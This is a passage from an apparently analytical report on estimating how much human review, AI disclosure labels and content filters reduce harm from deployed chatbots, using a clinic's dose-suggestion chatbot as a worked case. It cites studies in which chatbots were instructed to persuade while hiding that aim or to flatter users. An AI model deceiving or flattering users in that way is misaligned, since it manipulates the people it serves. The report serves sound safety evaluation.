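| Scope | A clinician reviews every message that suggests starting, stopping or changing a drug, its dose or its timing | A monthly check of messages that went out without review |
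| Reviewer | A doctor, nurse or pharmacist with a licence to prescribe blood-pressure drugs | Licence checks at hiring and at each renewal |
| Authority | The reviewer can approve, alter or reject a draft without anyone else's consent | Account permissions, and a log of changes |
| Information | The reviewer sees the patient's own message and a medicines list that comes straight from the medical record, not from the prompt | A test in which the prompt omits a drug |
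| Time | The clinic schedules at least four minutes of reviewing time per draft | Staff rosters set against the number of drafts |
| Seeded-error test | Each quarter the clinic mixes 29 drafts with known dosing errors into the queue, and reviewers catch all of them | Test results, including the errors used |
| Record | The software stores the draft, the final reply, the reviewer's name, and the times of opening and decision | An export of the log |
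| No reviewer available | The software holds the draft, sends the patient a fixed message with a reply time and advice on when to seek urgent help, and alerts the duty manager after two hours | A quarterly drill with every reviewer logged out |

Clinicians can meet the time requirement in this case. The chatbot makes 4,000 suggestions a year, or about 16 each working day, so spending four minutes on each takes just over an hour a day. But meeting the requirement shows only that clinicians had enough time to review the suggestions. A clinician can leave a draft open during a phone call, and the log would record what looks like a long, careful review.

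The seeded-error test checks whether reviewers use the time well. If they caught only 90% of errors, their chance of catching 29 in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. A perfect score is therefore fairly strong evidence that they catch at least 90% of errors like the seeded ones, the figure promised in the clinic's module. A clinic that wanted to allow one miss would need 46 seeded errors for the same confidence, and should choose the number before the test starts. Clinicians may not be able to reach 90% at all, however the condition is worded.

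The clinic should build the test's seeded drafts from old messages with the identifying details changed, and the software must never send one to a patient, even if a clinician approves it. The clinic should also break down the results by reviewer and shift, since good results from the daytime team could hide poor results from a tired clinician who works alone at night.

The last row of the table involves a trade-off. Holding the draft protects the patient from a wrong dose, but a patient who gets dizzy when she stands up could fall while she waits. The fixed message therefore has to include urgent advice, and a clinician should write it in advance instead of leaving it to the model. Similarly, the 61508 Association says software makers' manuals must describe the safe state a program returns to after certain failures.

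A condition this detailed will put off some clinics, and others may sign it and do nothing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* warns of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already wanted to believe. Drills and seeded errors make paper safety harder because a clinic can fail them, but only if someone looks at the results. The clinic can send the developer much of the evidence without sharing any medical data. It could report how many drafts the chatbot wrote, how many a clinician reviewed, how many seeded errors the reviewers caught and whether the drill worked.

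### Unknown uses and unassessed installers

The comparison with engineering has a serious weakness. A car part is made for a known class of uses, and the company that installs it has safety engineers and independent reviewers. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list everything that customers will build with it, and a clinic can usually start using the model without having safety engineers or showing anyone a safety case.

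McDermid and colleagues say that analyzing a part out of context is similar in concept to the tests that AI developers run on their models. But the 61508 Association points out that engineers can class a failure as safe or dangerous only once they know the application. The developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't know the application.

Developers can write conditions for each use case instead of for the whole model. EN 50129 already has a suitable category between the generic product and the single installation. NEN calls it a generic application, meaning a system for a class of similar uses. One such class could be dose suggestions to outpatients on blood-pressure drugs. The developer would write the conditions once, and each clinic using that kind of chatbot would provide its own evidence of meeting them. A debt-advice service would need different conditions, with a different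 reviewer and different seeded errors.

Contracts can follow the same division. Some assumptions apply to every deployer, for example that it runs the model version the developer tested. Others matter only to a deployer that wants a particular guarantee, so a company that uses the model to write product descriptions can ignore the conditions on clinicians.

This reply works well for common, high-risk uses, where one carefully written condition can serve many deployers. It can't cover uses that nobody has thought of, and the developer shouldn't claim that deployers' safeguards reduce risk for those uses. A deployer may also change how it uses the model. If the clinic lets its chatbot advise on diabetes drugs as well, its reviewers may lack the right expertise and its seeded errors won't test for mistakes about those drugs, so the condition should state which drugs it covers and lapse for any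 others.

Writing conditions by use case also leaves no one to assess the installer. To fill that gap, the developer would have to pay an outside assessor, require the clinic to hire one, or inspect a sample of clinics itself.

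## Estimating what human review catches

A clinic can meet every condition on staffing, time and records and still send patients wrong doses, because a clinician can read a draft with the wrong dose and approve it. To prevent harm, the clinician has to notice the error, know the right dose and change the draft. A developer that wants to rely on this review in its safety argument needs to estimate how often clinicians do all three.

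In 2025, Biro and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the clinic's situation, and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises it. Twenty primary-care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area each reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patient messages before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, a doctor missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor fixed all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

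If the clinic's reviewers did equally well, about 13 of the year's 20 harmful suggestions would reach patients, instead of the two that the clinic's module allows. This estimate is rough because it comes from 20 doctors, four errors and no real patients. The clinic's reviewers might do better because they check one narrow kind of advice. They might also do worse, because a clinician who has approved 150 good drafts in a row has little reason to check the next one carefully. Only one draft in 200 at the clinic is harmful, or about one every two and a half weeks, whereas the doctors in the simulation met an error in more than a fifth of the drafts.

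*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots made little use of AI drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. But the drafts tended to be longer than what clinicians write themselves, so many of the edits may have just shortened them. A developer shouldn't treat a high edit rate as evidence that reviewers catch errors.

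### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, long before chatbots. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a much-cited 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey attributed it to how people divide limited attention, so it can affect conscientious reviewers as well as lazy ones. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases.

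*Augmentation or erosion* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

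Training doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, 44 physicians took 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to spot their errors, then diagnosed six cases. Half saw sound advice from ChatGPT, and half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The physicians didn't have to consult the AI or follow its advice, but the newsletter reports that they still anchored on its confident recommendations.

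Some reviewers do much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which an AI model for lung pathology got 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings wrong. Only 12 of those 120 met the strict definition of harm from adopting the model's error, although pathologists may have got some of the others wrong independently of the model. Pathologists look at the tissue themselves, which may be why they resist bad advice better than a doctor who skims a plausible paragraph. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check independently.

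Time pressure probably makes all this worse. One trial's registry entry on MedPath lists time constraints, fatigue and financial incentives as likely causes of automation bias, but this is the trial's rationale, not a result. Bad drafts also take up time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors at a large rural health system. A clinic that bought the chatbot to save time will be tempted to shorten reviews if correcting mistakes takes up the time it saves.

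Reviewers may also lose skill, since a clinician who no longer chooses doses herself could get worse at spotting a wrong one. The evidence for this is thin, and the warnings about trainees in *Large language models in emergency medicine education* come mostly from opinion pieces and surveys. A developer can't yet estimate the size of this effect, but the clinic can check for it by comparing its seeded-error results from one year to the next.

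Finally, a reviewer may notice an error but lack the authority to correct it. Suppose a nurse notices 60% of wrong doses but has to persuade a busy doctor before changing one, and succeeds half the time. The review then stops only 30% of wrong doses. A seeded-error test that only asked her to flag errors would overestimate this as 60%, so the clinic should count the drafts that would have been corrected before going out.

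### Court filings with invented citations

Lawyers are a useful comparison because they risk losing their licence and can check a citation by looking it up. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contained AI-invented material, usually fake cases. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by October 2026, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company. Lawyers were responsible for 496 of the 1,598 cases known in June 2026, according to American Legal Blogger (2026).

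These counts can't give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers removed before filing. They do show that lawyers have failed hundreds of times to catch an error that a few minutes' work would expose, despite a professional duty to check and penalties for failing to. Riana Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. A developer that relies on review because the reviewers are licensed professionals should expect some of them not to check.

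### Errors that reviewers add

A reviewer can also change a correct output into a wrong one. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and 50 are wrong. The reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong ones, which leaves 20 errors. She also changes 2% of the 950 correct ones into wrong ones, which adds 19. Errors fall from 50 to 39, a cut of 22%, but a developer that tested only whether reviewers catch errors would claim a cut of 60%.

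In general, if *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs the reviewer corrects and *s* the share of right outputs she spoils, review cuts errors by *c* − *s*(1 − *e*)/*e*. The second term grows quickly as the model improves, because there are more right outputs to spoil for each wrong one to fix. The same reviewer gives very different results with different models:

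| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Corrected (60%) | Spoiled (2%) | Errors after review | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 16 | 96 | Down 52% |
| 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 | Down 22% |
| 20 | 12 | 19.6 | 27.6 | Up 38% |
| 5 | 3 | 19.9 | 21.9 | More than four times as many |

The clinic's model, with one harmful suggestion in 200, belongs in the last row. Reviewers who caught 60% of its errors would reduce the total only if they made fewer than about 0.3% of the good drafts harmful, or 12 a year. Such harmful changes may well be rare, since most needless changes to a good draft, such as rewording a sentence or asking the patient to come in, do no harm. But the clinic has to measure how often they happen, so the seeded-error test should include good drafts too, and someone should check what the reviewers did to them.

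Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in a study of skin disease, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In the study, 46 physicians answered 16 questions each, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The advice led them to correct 110 wrong answers and change 23 right ones to wrong.

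A safety argument for a model needs a different comparison, between the final answers and what the AI would have answered alone. The study's counts imply this breakdown:

| Physician's first answer | AI's answer | Decisions | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Viewed as reviewers of its answers, the physicians corrected 31 of its 92 errors, about a third, which is close to the rate in the patient-message simulation. But they also answered wrongly in 67 of the 644 cases where the AI was right, so their final answers contained 128 errors, compared with the AI's 92. The physicians were answering exam-style questions rather than checking drafts. A reviewer who had never committed to an answer might overrule the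 AI less often, but might also catch fewer of its mistakes.

### When the model is better than its reviewer

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

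Two tasks from one research group illustrate the difference. Both had the same design and used an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classified 81% of bird photographs correctly alone and 90% with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so people working with AI probably do worse than the AI alone more often now.

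Trials with doctors have found similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews later trials, including one from 2026, in which AI improved physicians' work but physicians using it still didn't necessarily outperform the AI alone.

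The gap is now very wide on some tasks. Microsoft published a study in *Science* in October 2026 of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the test. The system starts with a short case summary and has to ask questions and order tests. One program reveals the results on request, and another scores the final diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

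Nobody in the study reviewed MAI-DxO's diagnoses, but its results show that doing so would be hard. In 100 complex cases, the system gets 17 wrong. A reviewer who corrected a third of those would remove about six errors, but wrongly overturning six of the 83 correct diagnoses, or 7%, would cancel that benefit. On their own, the physicians reached the right diagnosis in barely a third of cases, so they would often disagree with the system and would usually have to defer to it. A reviewer who defers that often will also let most of the 17 errors through.

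The best reply to this is that checking a diagnosis can be much easier than finding it. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may recognise it at once when she sees the test result. The study also compared the system with individual physicians on simulated cases, and a team of specialists might do far better. Still, a developer shouldn't count review as reducing diagnostic errors of this kind until someone has tested, on the same cases, the model alone, the reviewer alone and the reviewer checking the model. Without results for the model alone, the developer can't tell whether the reviewer helps.

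### Reasons to require review anyway

An error count treats all errors alike, but reviewers may be most useful for catching the rare disastrous ones. Suppose that five of the 50 errors in the same 1,000 outputs are gross, such as a tenfold overdose, and that each does 20 times the harm of an ordinary error. If an ordinary error does one unit of harm, the total is 45 + 100 = 145 units. A reviewer catches all five gross errors and 25 ordinary ones, but introduces ordinary errors into 19 correct outputs. As before, she corrects 60% of the errors and the number of errors falls by only 22%, but harm falls by 73%, from 145 units to 39.

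That calculation assumes that reviewers reliably catch gross errors. The invented court cases are a reason to doubt this, because a fake precedent is about as gross as a legal error can be. The clinic can test the assumption by seeding some tenfold overdoses and reporting those results separately.

Review also gives people someone to hold responsible. A court can fine the lawyer who signed the brief, and a patient can complain about the clinician who approved her dose. Someone refused a loan can appeal to a person who can reverse the decision and consider facts the model wasn't given. These are good reasons for a developer to require review even where its effect on accuracy is doubtful. But being able to appeal a wrong decision doesn't make wrong decisions rarer, so the developer should present these benefits in a separate claim about accountability and redress.

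### Designs that help reviewers

Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference on average. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

Showing sources can help or hurt. When the AI in the skin-disease study was right and the physician was wrong, physicians adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34% if they didn't. When the AI was wrong and the physician was right, apparent support cut the share who kept their answer from 92% to 35%. The last two figures rest on only 48 decisions, but the drop is large. Besides the medicines list, the clinic's screen should show the relevant passage of the dosing guideline, so that the clinician can check the draft against it rather than rely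 on a citation.

Feedback looks more promising. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies behind the meta-analysis and found that explanations went with better teamwork when people learned how their decisions turned out, and with worse teamwork when they didn't. The comparison is across studies, so other differences between them could explain the result. Raw outcomes may also be too hard to learn from. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians an AI that misclassified patients' sensitivity to a fictitious drug. The physicians kept trusting it despite the patients' results, and in one experiment didn't notice that the drug had no effect. At the clinic, a patient's dizziness after a dose change could have many causes, so telling a clinician the same day that she missed a seeded error is much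 clearer feedback.

The reviewer could also decide before she sees the AI's answer. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* found that statistically combining diagnoses from physicians and language models beat either group alone, because the two make different mistakes. The clinician could enter her own dose first, and the software could send any large disagreement to a colleague. This would take her longer than reading a draft, so the clinic might reserve it for the riskiest changes.

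Most of these results come from experiments with written cases, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* makes the same point about the randomised evidence on diagnosis. Until a deployer has results from its own review queue, a developer has little basis for assuming that reviewers of written drafts catch much more than a third of the errors. The developer should also subtract any errors the reviewers add from the number they catch.

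## Estimating whether telling users they are talking to AI reduces harm

A notice telling users they are talking to AI can reduce harm only by changing what they do next. If a medical chatbot suggests a wrong dose, a clinician's review can stop the error before the patient sees it, but a notice above the chat window doesn't correct it. The notice prevents harm only if the patient would otherwise have thought a person was writing, she sees and believes it, and knowing she is talking to AI makes her act more safely.

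Lawmakers and developers hope disclosure will prevent deception about who is speaking, undue persuasion, over-reliance on advice, and emotional dependence on a chatbot. The evidence differs so much from one harm to the next that a developer should estimate the effect of disclosure on each separately.

### Deception about who is speaking

People usually recognise a chatbot without help. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults chat with an AI and then asked who they had been talking to. Whether or not they had seen an AI label, 98% to 99% said it was an AI chatbot. Of those who had seen no label, 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing one. In a product like the chatbot tested, a label can correct the beliefs of one or two people in a hundred.

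It is much harder to tell who wrote a piece of text. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Without a label, 31% thought an AI had written it, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. With an AI label, 94.6% thought an AI had written it, so the label cut the share who didn't realize this from 69% to about 5%. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, 94.4% of people who read AI-written messages thought that humans had written them.

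A written label won't help young children who can't read. ConnectSafely's *AI Isn't Human, But It Can Feel as Though It Is* quotes an assessment of AI toys by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which found that young children "cannot reliably distinguish AI from real people".

The clinic is in between, since its chat window looks like a chatbot but patients may credit the replies to the clinician who approves them. The clinic could ask a sample of patients, before and after it adds the notice, who wrote the last reply they received. If 40% wrongly named the clinician before and 4% did so afterwards, the notice would have removed nine tenths of the deception but none of the year's 20 harmful dose suggestions.

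The labels in these experiments were also hard to miss. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had to stay on a page with the label for at least ten seconds, and a banner stayed on screen throughout the chat. Afterwards, 97.8% remembered the label correctly. Fewer people would probably remember a line of small grey type at the bottom of a web page.

### Persuasion

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their experiment mainly to test whether labeling a chatbot as AI makes it less persuasive. They finished it two days before Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to require such notices. Each participant rated one of 60 policy proposals on a 100-point scale, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. They chose proposals on which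 an earlier study had found chatbots persuasive, so that there would be a persuasive effect for the label to reduce.

All participants talked to the same chatbot, which had no information about what they had seen. One group saw no label. Another saw a card with the EU's badge for AI-generated content and a statement that the other party was "an AI chatbot, not a person". The third group's card also included the position the chatbot would argue for, its exact instructions, and a warning that these told it to hide its aim.

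| What participants saw | Number of participants | Average shift towards the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 509 | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 points |
| AI label, persuasive intent and instructions | 497 | 6.3 points |

An experiment may find no significant difference simply because it was too small. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out any effect larger than a limit chosen in advance. They set the limit at 3.7 points in either direction, and the test ruled out a larger effect from the AI label. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the AI label and no label was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08.

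That limit is rather loose for a safety argument, because 3.7 points is 29% of the shift in the group without a label. The confidence interval is narrower, but it still includes a reduction of about 16% in that shift. The plain label may have had a small benefit, but the experiment gives a developer no reason to assume one.

An AI label can fail to reduce persuasion even when it changes what people believe about the author, as it did in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. Messages in that experiment moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, and the label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). So Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's suggestion that their label failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI can't be the whole explanation. The label used by Gallegos and colleagues described the author as an "expert AI model",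 which may have added some authority, and the data reflect attitudes to AI in 2024. Still, the two experiments together suggest that people judge a factual argument mostly on its content, whoever they think wrote it.

The main contrary evidence comes from a health study, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), in which people debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Some knew it was an AI, while others believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among those who knew and 13 points among those who believed they were talking to a person.

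The health study compared a chatbot labelled as AI with one posing as a human, which most developers' rules already forbid, and not with an unlabelled one, so the result may not mean that a label nearly halves a health chatbot's influence. The researchers also left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. An earlier experiment with a similar design, which covered conspiracy theories in general, found no difference between the AI and human labels. The chatbot in the health study was correcting a false belief, so a label that reduced its influence would have done harm. The clinic's patients might likewise discount good advice along with bad.

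### Warnings about intent

Telling people what the chatbot was trying to do worked much better than telling them only that it was an AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the fuller card cut the shift by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone, and its estimated effect had the same direction for all 60 proposals. Participants who saw it argued back more in their heads and rated the chatbot as more manipulative. They also thought worse of the campaign's methods and supported heavier penalties for it. A campaign therefore has a good reason to omit such a card or word it vaguely, and a developer relying on the card would need to see its wording.

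A general warning may be enough to reduce political persuasion by AI. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before chatting with an AI, some participants read a few sentences stating that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. Warnings cut the change in political attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Also telling participants which position the AI would argue for made no significant difference. The warnings did not significantly affect participants' general trust in AI.

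The size of the reduction is less certain than that interval suggests. The reduction is about two points on a 100-point scale, and in the second experiment the effect of the general warning on its own fell just short of statistical significance. But a general warning is practical because a developer can write it once and require every deployer to show it, without relying on deployers to describe their own aims honestly.

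Disclosure of intent had less effect in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book with the help of a chatbot that promoted a random fifth of the catalogue. A promoted book was chosen by 61.2% of people without disclosure and 55.5% of those who saw an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels on the books. About 20% would have picked one by chance, so disclosure removed roughly 14% of the excess over chance, but the difference was not statistically significant.

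Shoppers may mind being nudged towards a book less than being nudged towards a policy. Either way, a developer shouldn't assume that the halving found in politics applies to a sales chatbot. Salvi and colleagues tested labels on products, so their results also don't show how customers react to learning that the salesperson is a machine. A shop could measure this by randomly varying when its sales chatbot identifies itself as AI. It would need to track complaints and returns as well as sales, because a drop in sales could mean that customers avoided bad purchases or missed good ones.

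### Over-reliance on advice

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with an AI instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Throughout the chat, some saw a banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human". The banner had no detectable effect on how much people trusted the chatbot, how sure they were that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

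Two other groups saw stronger banners, which warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those banners lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had no reliable effect on how people judged their own behaviour or what they meant to do about the conflict. So a developer that cites a survey in which a warning made users more sceptical still has to show that the warning changed how they acted.

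It is unclear why warnings halve political persuasion but do so little here. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, a feeling none of the banners changed. People may also accept that an AI flatters other users while doubting that it flatters them.

None of this directly tests a disclaimer such as "This is not medical advice" or "Check with a lawyer". Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether a warning that a chatbot "may make mistakes" would be just as limited. They also cite a study in which a short lesson in AI literacy did not make people rely less on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. Ballot and colleagues cite research in which people trusted medical advice less when it carried an AI label, but here too, trust is a poor predictor of what people do.

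A medical disclaimer will probably do little to reduce harm, because it applies equally to every message and can't help a patient tell one harmful dose suggestion from 199 sound ones. If it makes her more cautious, she may also ignore good advice.

The clinic could measure both effects with volunteers and invented cases, since it can't send wrong doses to real patients. It would randomly show them no label, a plain AI label or a fuller disclaimer, and record how often they followed right and wrong advice. Suppose the disclaimer cut both rates by a fifth, from 60% to 48% for wrong advice and from 90% to 72% for right advice. If five in every 1,000 suggestions were wrong, the disclaimer would prevent 0.6 wrong dose changes per 1,000 suggestions and lead patients to ignore about 179 more right ones.

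A more specific instruction, such as "If this dose is more than double your current one, phone us before you take it," might work better because it gives the patient something she can check. The clinic would have to test this wording too, and its software could make the same check more reliably than she can.

How a company presents its chatbot could matter more than whether it tells users the chatbot is AI. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) found that short videos presenting language models as machines or as companions changed what people believed about them and, to some extent, how much people relied on them. A clinic that gave its chatbot a nurse's name and photograph might undo any benefit of telling patients it is AI.

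### Emotional dependence

People who use companion chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support soon forget a single notice that they are talking to AI, so some US states require regular reminders. New York requires them at least every three hours. In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that such reminders may be useless or even harmful. Their opinion paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment.

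UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* and Higley's (2026) interview with Campos-Castillo in *Ask the expert* explain why reminders may not help. People who are close to a chatbot already know that it isn't human, so a reminder gives them no new information. Many confide in it because a machine won't judge them or gossip, and confiding deepens attachment. A reminder could therefore encourage the dependence it is meant to prevent. It could also distress lonely people by reminding them that their only companion isn't human.

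Other research also describes users who already knew they were talking to AI. Oduro (2026) reports in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* that people interviewed by the research institute Data & Society about using chatbots for emotional support knew they weren't talking to a human. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) found in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* that teenagers who knew their companion was artificial still felt guilt, obligation, grief and distress. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because they felt there was no one else.

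These studies show that people can know a chatbot is a machine and still become attached to it, but not that reminders have no effect. Researchers who recruit attached users would miss anyone who lost interest after a few reminders and stopped using the chatbot. Interviews also can't show that a reminder, rather than loneliness itself, made anyone sadder. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry most that a reminder could lead a vulnerable person to think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot. They cite a young person's final message expressing that wish, but the message can't show whether reminders played any part.

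No published trial appears to have randomly assigned users of companion chatbots to get reminders or not. The nearest evidence comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, who tested a plain banner. It didn't change how cared for people felt or how much they wanted to use the chatbot again. But the test covered one short conversation about a conflict, and dependence develops over weeks.

Researchers could vary the wording and timing of reminders in a longer trial, similar to the one in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In that trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks, and the researchers varied how strongly it sought a relationship with them. They measured how sad people felt when conversations ended, how much they relied on the AI, and whether they chose to say goodbye to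 it at the end.

Their results also suggest that developers can reduce dependency themselves by training models to be less relationship-seeking. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed signs of dependency, meaning that they wanted the AI more while liking it less. This approach would be based on evidence from a randomised trial and would not rely on deployers to show a notice.

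The advice to lawmakers conflicts. Oduro doesn't consider notices the most effective protection, but still recommends regular reminders of a chatbot's limits and of the signs of dependence, including during emotional exchanges. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, suggest that lawmakers consider limiting reminders to emotional or intimate conversations. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders could do the most damage in those conversations, and want research on when to pause them. A developer that requires repeated reminders should list distress as a possible side effect and ask its deployers to watch for it.

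### Reasons to disclose anyway

People have a right to know what they are dealing with, even if the knowledge doesn't change what they do. The blood-pressure patient may be happy for software to collect her readings but not to draft her treatment, and she can't refuse the drafting unless she knows about it. Gallegos and colleagues note that labels can help people make informed decisions about what they read, whatever their effect on persuasion.

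Disclosure also lets people ask for a human, because a patient who thinks she is already writing to her clinician has no reason to ask for one. The notice should therefore include a way to reach a person and an accurate estimate of the wait, and the clinic should send test requests to check that someone answers.

The case for disclosure is strongest where people can't easily tell that they are talking to AI. Someone phoned about an unpaid bill may hear a natural voice and has no chat window to look at. Almost everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment recognised the AI, but they were typing to a chatbot in an online study, so the result is no guide to whether people would recognise AI on the phone. A customer who takes the voice for an employee might believe that the company has personally promised her more time to pay. The AI should identify itself aloud at the start of the call,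 and the company could check that this works by asking a sample of people afterwards whom they had spoken to.

These are good reasons for a developer to require disclosure from every deployer. They support a separate claim, that users know they are dealing with an AI and can reach a person. The accountability that human review provides also supports a separate claim.

### How much a plain label may count for

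A developer should not count on a plain AI label to reduce persuasion, over-reliance or dependence unless its own trial shows a reduction. It can assume that a warning about persuasion has some effect in political conversations, but the assumed reduction should be smaller than the 48% that Orchinik and Rand found. They tested single conversations, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that such disclosures may lose their effect as people get used to them.

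| Harm | Reduction to attribute to a plain AI label | Evidence that would justify more |
|---|---|---|
| Deception about who is speaking | Almost none for an obvious chatbot; most of it for text that people can't identify, if they notice the label | A survey of the product's own users, with and without the label |
| Undue persuasion | None | A trial of the label in the same kind of conversation |
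| Over-reliance on advice | None | A trial that counts how often people follow both right and wrong advice |
| Emotional dependence | None, with distress listed as a possible side effect of reminders | A trial over several weeks that varies the reminders |

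## Estimating what content moderation and domain restrictions stop

Unlike a notice, software can stop a harmful message before the patient sees it. The clinic already filters messages for signs of self-harm and restricts its chatbot to blood-pressure drugs. A developer can count such safeguards only against harms the safeguards can detect. The self-harm filter could work perfectly and still let through all 20 of the year's harmful dose suggestions, because a polite message with a wrong dose shows no signs of self-harm.

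### How the safeguards work

A moderation filter is a classifier, usually a separate, smaller model, that scores each message and draft reply for categories such as violence, hate or self-harm. The software blocks or holds anything that scores above a threshold.

A deployer can also restrict the subject in the system prompt by telling the model to discuss only blood-pressure drugs. With retrieval, the software searches a set of approved documents, such as dosing guidelines, and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. The rule that the model must answer only from those passages is often just another instruction, so the model may still draw on what it learned in training.

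An allow-list in ordinary code doesn't depend on the model following instructions. The model proposes an action, such as booking an appointment, and a program carries it out only if the action is on the list and meets the clinic's conditions. Age and account checks limit who can open the chatbot.

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
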